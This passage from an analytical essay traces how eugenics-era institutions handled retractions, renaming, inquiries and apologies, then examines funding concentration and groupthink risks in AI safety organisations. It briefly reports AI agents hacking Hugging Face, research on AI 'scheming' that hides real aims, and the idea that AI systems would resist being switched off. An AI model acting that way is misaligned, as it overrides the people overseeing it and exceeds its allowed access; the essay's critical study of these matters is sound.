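The new editors also inherited Haier's decision not to retract a 2010 paper in which Lynn and Meisenberg argued that national IQs are valid because they correlate with skin colour. That argument assumes its own conclusion. In September 2025 a critic asked the new editors to reconsider, as Replication Index's *ChatGPT Recommends Retraction of Racist Article in the Journal "Intelligence"* (2025) records.

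### Motive

In 2020 the journal *Psychological Reports* began to retract articles by J. Philippe Rushton, five in all. It called the research unethical, scientifically flawed and "based on racist ideas and agenda". Zack Cernovsky, a long-standing critic, told Retraction Watch that he had been "astonished" when the journal published Rushton (*Psychology journal retracts two articles for being unethical, scientifically flawed*, 2020).

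Scientific flaws, if the articles had them, were sufficient grounds for retraction, and the agenda would not have made sound articles false. Fisher devised his method for dividing up a trait's variance while campaigning for eugenics, and Penrose then used it against eugenics. A journal that retracted papers because of their authors' aims would also have to retract Fisher's.

Motives are still a good guide to where errors are likely. Lynn said he wanted to "have a go at the rehabilitation of eugenics", which gave anyone who knew this a reason to check how he chose his samples. But the check itself used only the samples' features and scores, so its result didn't depend on his motives.

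Motives are also hard to agree on. Sear's group calls Lynn's work "explicitly motivated by white supremacist ideology", and cites his statements about immigration and European civilisation. Carl answers that Lynn gave East Asians the highest scores. This argument does not change any of the figures in the table, and neither did Ulster University's decision in 2018 to withdraw Lynn's emeritus title after students objected to his views.

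### Springer Nature's guidance on harm

American review boards may not count the long-range effects of research as a risk. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature Human Behaviour*, tried to fill this gap in 2022 with *Editorial Principles and Guidance*, the policy that Urs attacked. It covers people who "may be harmed" by a publication although they took no part in the research. Editors have to weigh such harms against the benefits, and they must count knowledge as a benefit even if it has no obvious use. In severe cases they may refuse or retract four kinds of content:

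- content that assumes one human group is inherently superior or inferior to another;
- content that undermines a group's rights and dignity, "or could reasonably be perceived to undermine" them;
- text or images that disparage a person or group;
- work written from a "singular, privileged" perspective that excludes other voices but presents itself as general.

Under the policy, authors should also define the groups they compare, justify the categories and explain whether they controlled for influences such as nutrition and income. Reviewers can check for these details, which would improve papers on any side of the argument. It is much harder to check whether somebody could reasonably perceive an affront to dignity, because that depends on the readers as well as the paper.

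The biologist Jerry Coyne objected that harm is "often in the gut of the beholder". In a 2022 piece titled *Nature*, published on Why Evolution Is True, he added that he had reviewed hundreds of manuscripts and could not remember one that smacked of bigotry. If his experience is typical, editors hardly need the policy, though they would also have few occasions to abuse it.

An essay in The Conversation makes a stronger objection, using the case of Edward Clarke, a nineteenth-century Harvard professor. Clarke claimed that higher education made women infertile by diverting energy to the brain, and his book strengthened opposition to admitting women to universities. The essay argues that the problem was his bad science, and that women would have wanted to know if he had been right. It also warns that almost any interest can be described as a right, so organised groups will press editors to withdraw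 findings they dislike, and editors will judge harm by their own politics.

The history of eugenics supports this warning. The editor of the *Journal of Heredity* thought the errors in Goddard's genetics mattered less than the danger to the race, and could have used a harm policy to keep criticism of Goddard's work out of print.

The editors of *Nature Human Behaviour* answered some of this in the editorial that introduced the policy. They argued that existing ethics rules ignore people who do not take part in a study, promised to use the policy cautiously, and said that nobody should discourage research merely because it is controversial. These commitments are sensible, but outsiders can verify them only if the journal publishes how often it invokes the policy and why.

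There is little public record of its use. Research Square, Springer Nature's server for unreviewed papers, withdrew an article connected with Lynn's data, citing its standards of "integrity and respect for all individuals". *Evolutionary Psychological Science*, a Springer Nature journal, kept its paper, and the company added a note about criticisms of the data only after Sear's group had asked for comment. This record doesn't look like mass censorship, but it would not include manuscripts that journals refused.

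A publisher can also retract a disputed paper on procedural grounds. In 2023 Springer retracted an article in *Archives of Sexual Behavior* about parents' reports of sudden gender dysphoria in their children. An open letter had attacked the journal for publishing it. Springer said the parents had not given written consent to publication in a scholarly journal, but Michael Bailey, a co-author, called the decision censorship. Springer could best have answered him by showing that it checks consent just as strictly in surveys nobody complains about.

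### Should psychology follow genetics?

Kevin Bird, one of Sear's co-authors, made a broader case with the historian John Jackson and the psychologist Andrew Winston in *Confronting scientific racism in psychology* (2024). They argue that psychologists still publish claims about genetic racial differences in intelligence that would not meet the standards of evolutionary biology and genetics. Human populations do not divide neatly into biological races, and heritability within groups does not explain gaps between them. The three want psychologists to reject this research, as they say geneticists have.

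The strongest version of the argument is that psychologists who make claims about genes should meet geneticists' standards of competence. Few papers in the hereditarian literature on race would meet them.

The American genetics societies avoided the subject of eugenics or hedged about it for decades, and their firmer statements are recent. The field is an awkward model for AI safety organisations because it changed its official position so slowly.

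Cofnas made the opposing case in a 2020 paper defending free inquiry. He argued that if genes do contribute to group differences, policies that assume otherwise will fail, and people will be unprepared for the moral consequences. This is a good reason not to reject a conclusion before seeing the evidence, which Anderson would call dogmatism, though it neither shows that genes do contribute nor excuses weak studies. An editor can require anyone who attributes a gap between groups to genes to rule out environmental explanations. The editor should also ask for comparable evidence from anyone who attributes the whole gap to the environment.

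### Accepting studies before the results are known

An editor who knows a paper's conclusion may judge its methods more kindly or more harshly because of it. Registered reports remove this possibility by dividing the review into stages:

1. The authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the authors revise it.
3. The editor accepts the study in principle.
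4. The authors carry it out, and reviewers check that they followed the plan.
5. The journal publishes the paper whatever the result.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but in only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

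A little arithmetic shows how odd the higher figure is. Suppose a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which is good by psychology's standards, and a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect that does not exist. If a share *t* of the hypotheses are true, the expected share of positive results is

0.8*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*)

Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80 per cent of results would be positive. A rate of 96 per cent therefore suggests that researchers left negative results unpublished, or adjusted their analyses or hypotheses until the results supported the hypotheses. A rate of 44 per cent is consistent with about half the hypotheses being true, which is more believable.

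Scheel and her colleagues did not assign studies to the two formats at random, so the format may not explain the whole gap. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often do because they doubt the original finding. But only about half of the reports that tested new ideas had positive results, still far below 96 per cent.

Registration would have made Lynn's method much harder to use. He would have had to state his rules for accepting samples before calculating their averages, and reviewers could then have checked his choices against those rules. He might still have looked at the scores first, since others had already published them. Reviewers also decide which questions deserve a study, and in 1912 they might well have accepted a plan from Goddard to trace feeblemindedness through family trees.

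### Telling reviewers about conflicts of interest

Medical journals usually require authors to declare payments and other interests, on the assumption that readers will then judge the work more carefully. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), which covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2014 and 2018. Only half of the reviewers received the authors' full declarations before they started. All reviewers rated the manuscripts' overall quality from 1 to 5.

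| Manuscripts | Average rating without declarations | Average rating with declarations | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.70 | 2.74 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Those with declared conflicts | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |

Declarations did not appear to make reviewers more sceptical. Ratings of papers with conflicts rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and the confidence interval makes a drop of more than 0.05 points unlikely. The seven more specific quality ratings did not change.

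The trial covered one journal and measured reviewers' ratings, so it does not show how declarations affect editors or readers. It also does not show that the reviewers were wrong, because some declared interests have little to do with the paper and a sponsored study may be well conducted. If a company has biased a trial by comparing its drug with a weak competitor, a reviewer who knows about the payment still has to notice that the comparison is unfair.

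Such declarations would also have missed most of what mattered about Lynn. He could have declared his Pioneer Fund money, but the forms do not cover a wish to revive eugenics. To run their test, Wicherts and his colleagues needed to know which samples Lynn had rejected, not who funded him or what he believed. His books had never listed those samples, so the test was possible only because he and Meisenberg named them in 2010. A journal can require such a list from everyone who submits a review of other people's studies.

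## Renaming, historical inquiries and apologies

In 1954 Lionel Penrose changed the title of a journal, *Annals of Eugenics*, to *Annals of Human Genetics*. Over the next seventy years other institutions dropped the word "eugenics", took eugenicists' names off buildings and prizes, investigated their own past or apologised for it. These acts cost much less than closing a laboratory, so it is fair to ask whether anything else changed. A symbolic act changes what an organisation calls itself or what its leaders say about it, while a reform changes what it does. Four checks help to tell them apart:

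- **People:** Did the people in charge leave, or give up the old programme?
- **Questions:** Does the organisation study something else, or study it for another purpose?
- **Methods:** Would the new work survive the objections that critics made to the old?
- **Money:** Did the funder change, or the terms on which it pays?

The checks detect change, including change for the worse, such as when amateurs and fascist sympathisers took over the Eugenics Research Association. The order of events also matters, because a new name is only a promise of change if it comes first.

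### The Galton Laboratory

Penrose took over the Galton Laboratory in 1945, against Ronald Fisher's wishes. According to Aylward and colleagues, he avoided writing letters on paper headed "Department of Eugenics". The journal's subtitle under Pearson was "A Journal for the Scientific Study of Racial Problems", and under Fisher it described the journal as devoted to "the Genetic Study of Human Populations". Penrose shortened this to "A Journal of Human Genetics" before he changed the main title.

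Renaming Penrose's department took nine years longer than renaming the journal. An editor could rename a journal, but Galton's 1911 bequest had funded a professorship of eugenics, and administrators feared the legal and financial complications of changing its terms. Penrose could not start the process until he became head of the department when J. B. S. Haldane retired in 1957. In 1961 he was still complaining to the head of University College London (UCL) about the "stigma of eugenics". By 1963 his department was called the Department of Human Genetics and Biometry.

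Penrose thought genetics should help to treat and prevent disease, and by then his staff had moved from pedigrees and statistical surveys to medical and laboratory studies. The new names therefore described a reform that had already happened. In his editorial note of 1954, Penrose explained that the journal had come to consist almost entirely of human genetics and that it seemed "logical to recognise this trend". He gave no hint of a quarrel. This probably made the change easier to accept, and it let the university avoid discussing what Pearson and Fisher had done there.

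### The American Eugenics Society

The American Eugenics Society changed its journal's title from *Eugenics Quarterly* to *Social Biology* in 1969, and renamed itself the Society for the Study of Social Biology in 1972. The historian Edmund Ramsden uses the society's papers to trace the decision in *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (2006). Members approved the society's new name by 94 votes to 15. Their president, the demographer Dudley Kirk, evidently saw nothing wrong with the society's purposes, and reported that the old name had hindered them by causing misunderstandings the society could not dispel.

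Frederick Osborn, who had led the society's reorganisation, insisted in a reply to critics that the new name reflected a real change in thinking. He argued that genetic and cultural change depended on each other so closely that nobody could study one without the other. In the same reply, he called voluntary birth control one of the "great eugenic advances of our time", and added that it would have spread more slowly if people had promoted it for eugenic reasons. The society registered its old name under New York law to keep racists from using it. Osborn told his son that the old name would stay in "deep freeze until someone trustworthy comes along".

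The society had changed in some ways before 1969. It had used five conferences at Princeton to recruit leading geneticists and demographers, including Theodosius Dobzhansky, who chaired its board from 1969 to 1975. They used population surveys to study marriage and fertility, and opposed plans to breed towards an ideal human type. But they still wanted to influence who had children. They expected equal opportunity to lead people of similar talents to form couples, and many hoped that wider access to birth control would reduce births among the less successful.

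The society's publications are a poor guide to what its leaders thought. In a 1954 draft paper, Osborn warned that merging the races would endanger human evolution. He decided not to publish it because he feared "the ghosts of the old racial and social class bias". In 1968 he wrote privately to Curt Stern about meetings with Hermann Muller and a businessman to discuss a version of Muller's insemination scheme that would use donors from successful families. The organisers would make "no mention of 'superiority'".

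### The British society, and what stigma can do

The British Eugenics Society renamed itself the Galton Institute in 1989, after the man who coined the word "eugenics". It became the Adelphi Genetics Forum in 2021, a year after UCL removed Galton's name from a lecture theatre. The society's work had changed long before it was first renamed. After Parliament rejected the sterilisation bill in 1931, it gradually turned from campaigning to population research.

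| New name | People | Questions | Methods | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Human Genetics*, 1954, and Penrose's department, 1963 | New head in 1945 | From improving populations to treating disease | From pedigrees and surveys to medical and laboratory work | Galton's bequest remained |
| Society for the Study of Social Biology, 1972 | Much the same leaders before and after | Still who has children, but with less ranking by race and class | From pedigrees to population surveys, before the new name | The Population Council, which Osborn had led, supported the conferences |
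| Galton Institute, 1989, and Adelphi Genetics Forum, 2021 | Gradual turnover | From sterilisation to population research and genetics | From campaigning to research and education | The charity kept its endowment |

The new name did not cause the change in research in any of these cases. Ramsden explains the American case with the idea of stigma, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a mark that discredits whoever bears it. Osborn handled the stigma of eugenics partly by disclosure, criticising earlier eugenicists for their class and race prejudice, and partly by concealment. William Shockley hurt these efforts when he began using the word "eugenics" in 1966 for his claims about Black Americans. Osborn wrote to Shockley that he was "setting back" the study of eugenic problems. The new names of 1969 and 1972 came soon afterwards, so they reflect the word's reputation more than any discovery.

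Stigma did affect research, but indiscriminately. In the 1940s and 1950s many American demographers avoided anything to do with the genetic "quality" of populations, including questions with no connection to sterilisation or race. In 1965 three scientists who wanted demographers and geneticists to work together complained that the two groups were "abysmally ignorant of each other's fields". Stigma also attaches to words, so someone as careful as Osborn could escape much of it by choosing different ones.

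The four checks apply to any renamed organisation. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is impossible to tell from the new name alone whether its staff, research questions, tests or budget also changed.

### University College London's inquiry

Penrose reformed one department, but the rest of UCL kept its Galton Lecture Theatre, its Pearson Building and the Galton funds. According to Students' Union UCL, two funds with direct links to Galton were worth more than £800,000 in 2018. Between 2014 and 2017, James Thompson, an honorary lecturer, hosted a series on campus called the London Conference on Intelligence. Its speakers included white supremacists, and Thompson had not told the university who would speak or what they would discuss.

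The discovery of these conferences led UCL's provost, Michael Arthur, to set up an inquiry in late 2018. Iyiola Solanke, a law professor at the University of Leeds, chaired it, and most of the other members came from UCL. The terms of reference, which the historian of biology Joe Cain reprints in *ucl eugenics inquiry*, covered UCL's past role in eugenics, its current teaching, any money it still received and the names of its buildings. They did not mention the conferences, although these were the most recent failure of oversight and the one most relevant to the people running the university. A separate inquiry had dealt with the conferences in 2018, but UCL withheld its report until February 2020 and then published a redacted version.

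The terms also asked for an agreed report by July 2019. The report appeared on 28 February 2020, and ten of the committee's 16 members had refused to sign it. Cain, who was one of them, gave his reasons in *Review of UCL Eugenics Inquiry* (2020):

- The report concentrated on racism against Black and Asian people. Most eugenic research at UCL had targeted poor European migrants, Jews and disabled people.
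- It treated Galton as the main villain and let others off, including Fisher. It also ignored UCL's own critics of eugenics, such as Penrose.
- It relied on a timeline and long lists of quotations, and barely used the historical research the inquiry had gathered.
- The chair circulated it as a draft and never put it to a vote.

In a companion piece from the same *Review of UCL Eugenics Inquiry*, Cain adds that the committee did not ask departments what they taught about eugenics, search the university's course databases or report on student dissertations.

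In Research Professional News' *Division among UCL eugenics inquiry as official report condemned for failing university*, Solanke replied that the provost had welcomed the report and that the dissenters had drawn their recommendations from it. The two sets of recommendations do overlap, and Times Higher Education's *UCL to begin process of renaming buildings named after eugenicists* (2020) shows that the official report already called for new names and an apology. The dissenters also wanted signs explaining the new names, and a plan from every department for examining its own part in eugenics. The ten dissenters, listed in *MORE Group Recommendations* by Bressey, Cain and colleagues, include professors of statistics, genetics and psychology, who were asking for more scrutiny of their own disciplines.

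The official report acknowledged that the inquiry had limited time and resources and had not looked closely at Pearson and his successors. Cain thought 14 months and two paid researchers should have been enough. His most useful criticism was about management. He asked how anybody had been able to start a eugenics centre at UCL, and suggested possible causes including excessive deference to managers, too much discretionary money, people who knew how to work the system, and complacent oversight by people who were too alike. University leaders can address all of these problems, whereas condemning Galton requires no change from them.

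### Two inquiries by genetics societies

The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) approved a review of its history in 2020 and published the result in January 2023. ASHG lists the participants as its staff, the contractor Ripple Effect Communications, and a panel of 13 geneticists, historians and other scholars. The panel met four times to comment on a survey of several hundred sources and to suggest actions. At least three panel members were former presidents of the society.

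The society's board decided beforehand that the report would give examples rather than document incidents in depth. The panel's three guiding questions were how far genetic research had promoted scientific racism, how people had used the research to justify mistreatment, and when geneticists had spoken out. None of them covered what had kept the society from examining its past before 2020, which may be why the report never explains the delay that Resta and Paul complain about.

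Resta and Paul praise the society for acknowledging its past but find the report's history dated. The report's summary repeats the common belief that public support for eugenics collapsed after the war, which many historians now doubt. The report also lists abortion among the policies that eugenicists promoted, yet the American Eugenics Society called abortion murder in its 1926 catechism, except to save the mother's life. A specialist could have caught this mistake quickly. Opponents of abortion often repeat the claim, and the Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas linked abortion with eugenics in a 2019 opinion. Readers will be more inclined to believe the claim because it appears in an official acknowledgement of past wrongs.

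In February 2021 the executive committee of Britain's Genetics Society and the editors of *Heredity* invited three historians of science and a geneticist to write an independent account. A grant from the British Society for the History of Science supported their research in the Genetics Society's archive, where they found the minutes of the 1934 vote on speaking to the press. Their article is fairer to individuals than either of the other reports because it shows how Haldane, Fisher and Penrose changed their minds and contradicted themselves.

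| | UCL | ASHG | Genetics Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The provost | The board | The executive committee and the journal's editors |
| Who did the work | An outside chair, a mostly internal committee and two paid researchers | Staff and a contractor, with a panel of 13 | Three historians and a geneticist |
| From approval or invitation to publication | About 15 months | Two to three years | Five years |
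| Main gap | The recent conferences, current teaching and Galton's successors | Why the society took so long | Presidents other than the three it studied closely, and specific proposals |

The independent historians produced the best history, but they were slow. They submitted their article in September 2024, and the journal accepted it in March 2026. They also didn't give the society a list of actions to accept or refuse. UCL's inquiry was quicker and gave the university something to act on within months. An organisation that wants both good history and prompt proposals could commission the history from outsiders, publish it whatever it finds, and ask a separate group to propose changes by a fixed date. The outsiders should be free to study recent decisions as well as those of people long dead.

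### The apologies

The Carnegie Institution apologised on 12 August 2020 for its part in eugenics. In his statement, its president, Eric Isaacs, admitted that the institution had tried to distance itself from the subject. He called the research an attempt by prejudiced researchers to "pervert scientific inquiry", and accepted responsibility for empowering them. But he did not mention John Merriam or explain the delay after the 1935 review. He also confused the Eugenics Record Office with Charles Davenport's older biological station, which Carnegie had funded from the start.

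Isaacs promised that Carnegie would become more diverse, spread the lessons of its history and speak out whenever personal prejudice distorted science. He set no deadline or budget for any of this, and it would be hard to prove whether Carnegie had kept such promises.

The American Psychological Association (APA) was more specific. On 29 October 2021 its governing council voted unanimously to apologise for the APA's and psychology's part in systemic racism. According to Old Dominion University's summary of the apology and two further resolutions that the council passed, the APA admitted that it had ignored calls for change from its own members. It promised to reject science used to support white superiority, and to seek more money and opportunities for scholars of colour. In one resolution, the council told the chief executive to produce a long-term plan by August 2022.

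With a deadline and a named officer, members could at least tell whether the plan appeared on time. In 2024 the APA published its own account of what had followed the apology. This was better than silence, but an organisation that assesses itself will be tempted to count meetings and training sessions, which are easier to measure than whether psychologists treat or study people any better. A review by an outside body with access to the APA's records would have been more convincing.

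ASHG apologised in January 2023, both for its early leaders' part in eugenics and for its silence when others misused genetics. In *ASHG Documents and Apologizes for Past Harms of Human Genetics Research* (2023), the society announced six immediate actions:

1. Publish the report and the board's statement, including in its journal.
2. Give equity more weight in its meetings, journals and training.
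3. Continue to campaign for diversity in research.
4. Continue to make its leadership more diverse.
5. Stop using individuals' names for its awards until it had checked those people's links with eugenics and other harms.
6. Give diversity more priority in its plan for 2024 to 2028.

Anyone can check the first and fifth of these actions. The fourth concerns people, and the second and third could influence what geneticists study, but the society set no standard for how much change would be enough in any of the three. The society also pledged to oppose unjust uses of genetics consistently, but the six actions included no procedure for doing so, such as a rule that the board must answer within a month when members report a serious public error about heredity. Without such a procedure, a future board could hesitate just as the committee did over Arthur Jensen in 1970.

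### What became of the promises

UCL quickly kept its most visible promises. It apologised in January 2021 and removed Galton's and Pearson's names from rooms, buildings and prizes. The UCL Department of Statistical Science (2021) reports that the Galton Lecture Theatre became room 115, with a notice outside. The dissenters had asked for such signs, since new students would learn nothing from a room number alone.

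The university also started a Eugenics Legacy Education Project in September 2022. *Teaching 'difficult knowledge'* (2023), from the UCL Department of Statistical Science, describes the project as a direct result of the university's response to the inquiry. Project staff consulted people across the faculties and wrote guidance for lecturers who wanted to teach the history of eugenics in their own subjects. In *UCL Eugenics Legacy Education Project report 2025*, Knowler and Wright call silence and inaction forms of "disrepair" and argue for sustained work. The project did some of the study of teaching that the inquiry had not done. The guidance is optional, so its effect depends on how many lecturers use it now that the project has reported.

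American organisations faced a harder test in January 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their own diversity programmes and to act against those his administration considered illegal at universities, companies and nonprofits. Universities that depended on federal grants had a lot to lose. The APA has much more power over the profession through accrediting doctoral programmes in psychology than through apologising. In March 2025 its accrediting commission suspended the requirement that programmes show they were trying to recruit diverse students and staff, because it feared that programmes could not satisfy both the APA and the government. It still required programmes to teach trainees to respect cultural and individual differences.

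The suspended requirement was older than the apology, and it lasted about two months after the orders. It was one of the few rules through which the APA could change who enters psychology, though opponents can argue that recruitment by race is unfair or has little to do with correcting bad science. Apologies and new room names are much less exposed to such pressure because they don't need funding every year. Reforms of training and recruitment need continuing money and consent, so a new government or board can stop them without retracting the apology.

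Legal terms can make a change more durable. Galton's will helped keep the word "eugenics" in the title of a professorship for half a century, including some eighteen years when its holder, Penrose, wanted to drop it. Both groups on UCL's inquiry wanted the university to put Galton's money to new uses. If UCL wrote those uses into the legal terms of the funds, a later provost would find them about as hard to remove as Penrose found the old name.

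## How AI safety organisations could be captured

Many AI safety organisations depend on one main donor, as the Eugenics Record Office did. Others depend on the companies whose products they study, or on a government that can change their remit. A shared outlook or a convenient measure could also narrow their research agendas, even if no funder wanted that. Their dependence is well documented, but capture also requires people to hold on to a commitment when the evidence goes against it, and there is much less evidence that they do this.

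### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient's public records for 2025 list 189 grants worth $324.3 million from a fund for "Navigating Transformative AI" and 43 worth $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by Manifund, a smaller funder.

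| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

On these figures, Coefficient gave 72 per cent of the total in 2025 and will give 54 per cent in 2026. Both shares are rough, because some money appears in two rows and Coefficient's second fund is not only for AI. Without that fund, Coefficient's 2025 share falls to 67 per cent. But the public records also omit some very large grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments to AI safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion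 in 2026. These figures all exclude what companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

There are also fewer independent donors than the table suggests. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and about $5 million towards the first round of Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders.

A funder of this size can change a field by renewing some grants more often than others. Coefficient also increasingly decides what to start. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient's staff closed one of their open calls for proposals to make time for strategy and headhunting. They gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They approved $10 million for a mathematicians'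 institute 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Speed is valuable if dangerous AI is close, but it leaves little time for an outside reviewer like L. C. Dunn to object.

Coefficient Giving's leaders know about the danger. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger warned against thinking "we have all the answers" and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". In an earlier appeal to other donors, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures accounted for "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and that others could correct its blind spots. It added that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. Some have diversified. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters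 of FAR.AI, although one is a fund backed by an association of AI companies.

Funders also disagree with one another. Jaan Tallinn, who used his own money to found the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving programme, favours speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, which few AI companies would welcome. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says Coefficient refuses to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient has not funded the group, but the motive is Elmore's inference. No funder has published a comparison of rejected and accepted applications that would test her claim.

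Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and a non-voting observer on its board, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). His stake was expected to be worth billions when the company's shares began trading in November 2026. Yet he has said publicly that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast for society to control, which suggests that he isn't speaking to protect his investment.

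### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders could soon give far more than Moskovitz. They have each pledged 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropy. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price, but at the price of the public offering the pledges came to $112 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the company's filing does not treat them as legally binding. The founders have not settled on recipients, and most of their shares may stay locked up for up to a year. If they gave 1 per cent of the $112 billion to AI safety in one year, they would give $1.12 billion, more than Coefficient's expected total for 2026 in the table.

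Employees have pledged about $23 billion more in shares, by one estimate, and Anthropic's matching contributions could add $53 billion. Donors on this scale could influence safety organisations without attaching any conditions. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that the money will favour groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible, such as evaluators, over groups that want to halt AI development. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has noted that its employees could become major donors to nonprofits that might review the company. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives. If new donors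 take Coefficient's advice, the field will depend less on Moskovitz's fortune but will still depend on Coefficient's judgement.

So far this is a forecast. Much of the money may go to malaria nets or political campaigns, some evaluators refuse gifts from AI companies and their executives, and Anthropic's employees may disagree about what to support. The philosopher Leif Wenar, a severe critic of effective altruism, expects most of these employees to keep their promises and would be glad if they spent the money on improving their own industry. But he warns that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

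### AI companies as employers and gatekeepers

According to Berger, some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at AI companies. Several of its longest-serving AI strategists left in 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes one of these departures, for a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Since 2019, Coefficient has also funded MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Berger reports that MATS alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies.

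A company has reason to prefer safety research it can use. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its research on safety and interpretability in-house because such work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". This is not improper, and making a product safer may well help it sell. But some questions have public value and no commercial value, such as whether the company should stop training larger models. An employee who wants to study such a question has a weaker case for funding.

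Employees may also avoid such questions without being told to. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes an anonymous former OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's review of publications "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This is one person's account of one company, but the effect is plausible. It is also hard to detect, because a study that nobody starts leaves no rejected manuscript. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspects that this would be different now.

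Companies also control the models. In 2025, training one of the most capable models took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, so universities could not build their own. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best systems. A company that decides which outsiders may look inside its models could favour those friendly to it. NIH officials had a similar power when they held the only large dataset, because they could in effect decide who studied a question.

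Researchers may overestimate what they would gain by joining a company, since some employees report having little more access than academics. Outsiders can also study models that anyone may download. People with good connections to the companies do sometimes investigate them. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped conduct an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, over several days. This is evidence against the idea that companies silence the whole field, but we can learn little from it about researchers who never get access, or about questions that no incident has made public.

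### A shared outlook

People who share basic assumptions may never test them. AI safety researchers are unusually close to one another, and many came to the field through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good, or LessWrong, an online forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient, describes circles in London and the San Francisco Bay Area where researchers live together, date each other and socialise mostly among themselves.

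People outside these circles also worry about catastrophe. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the same community, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. But only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and worried people may have been more likely to reply.

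AI experts are more likely to share the field's concern about catastrophic risks than to know its arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off. Critics can take this as a sign that a small group has developed its theory in isolation, while safety researchers can answer that many sceptics have rejected a theory they do not know.

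Safety researchers also disagree about what to do. In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed people in the field. They shared a belief in the danger, but most did not think that current work was on track to solve the problem in time.

In 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences to measure how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research. They classed work on dangers such as AI systems that deceive people as safety, and work on present harms such as social bias as ethics. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the groups. If the groups were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, about half of all collaborations would be between the groups. But specialists in every field mostly write with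 people who do similar work, so the figures show that the two groups are separate but not whether either ignores good evidence from the other.

Research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims, is a more specific case. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared it with attempts half a century ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted the animals to succeed and read too much into their gestures. Summerfield's team warned that the small, overlapping group of authors who study scheming, and who already expect very powerful AI soon, might make the same mistake. They took the risk of scheming seriously and asked for better experimental controls. This is the kind of criticism Longino wants, and it came partly from inside a safety institute.

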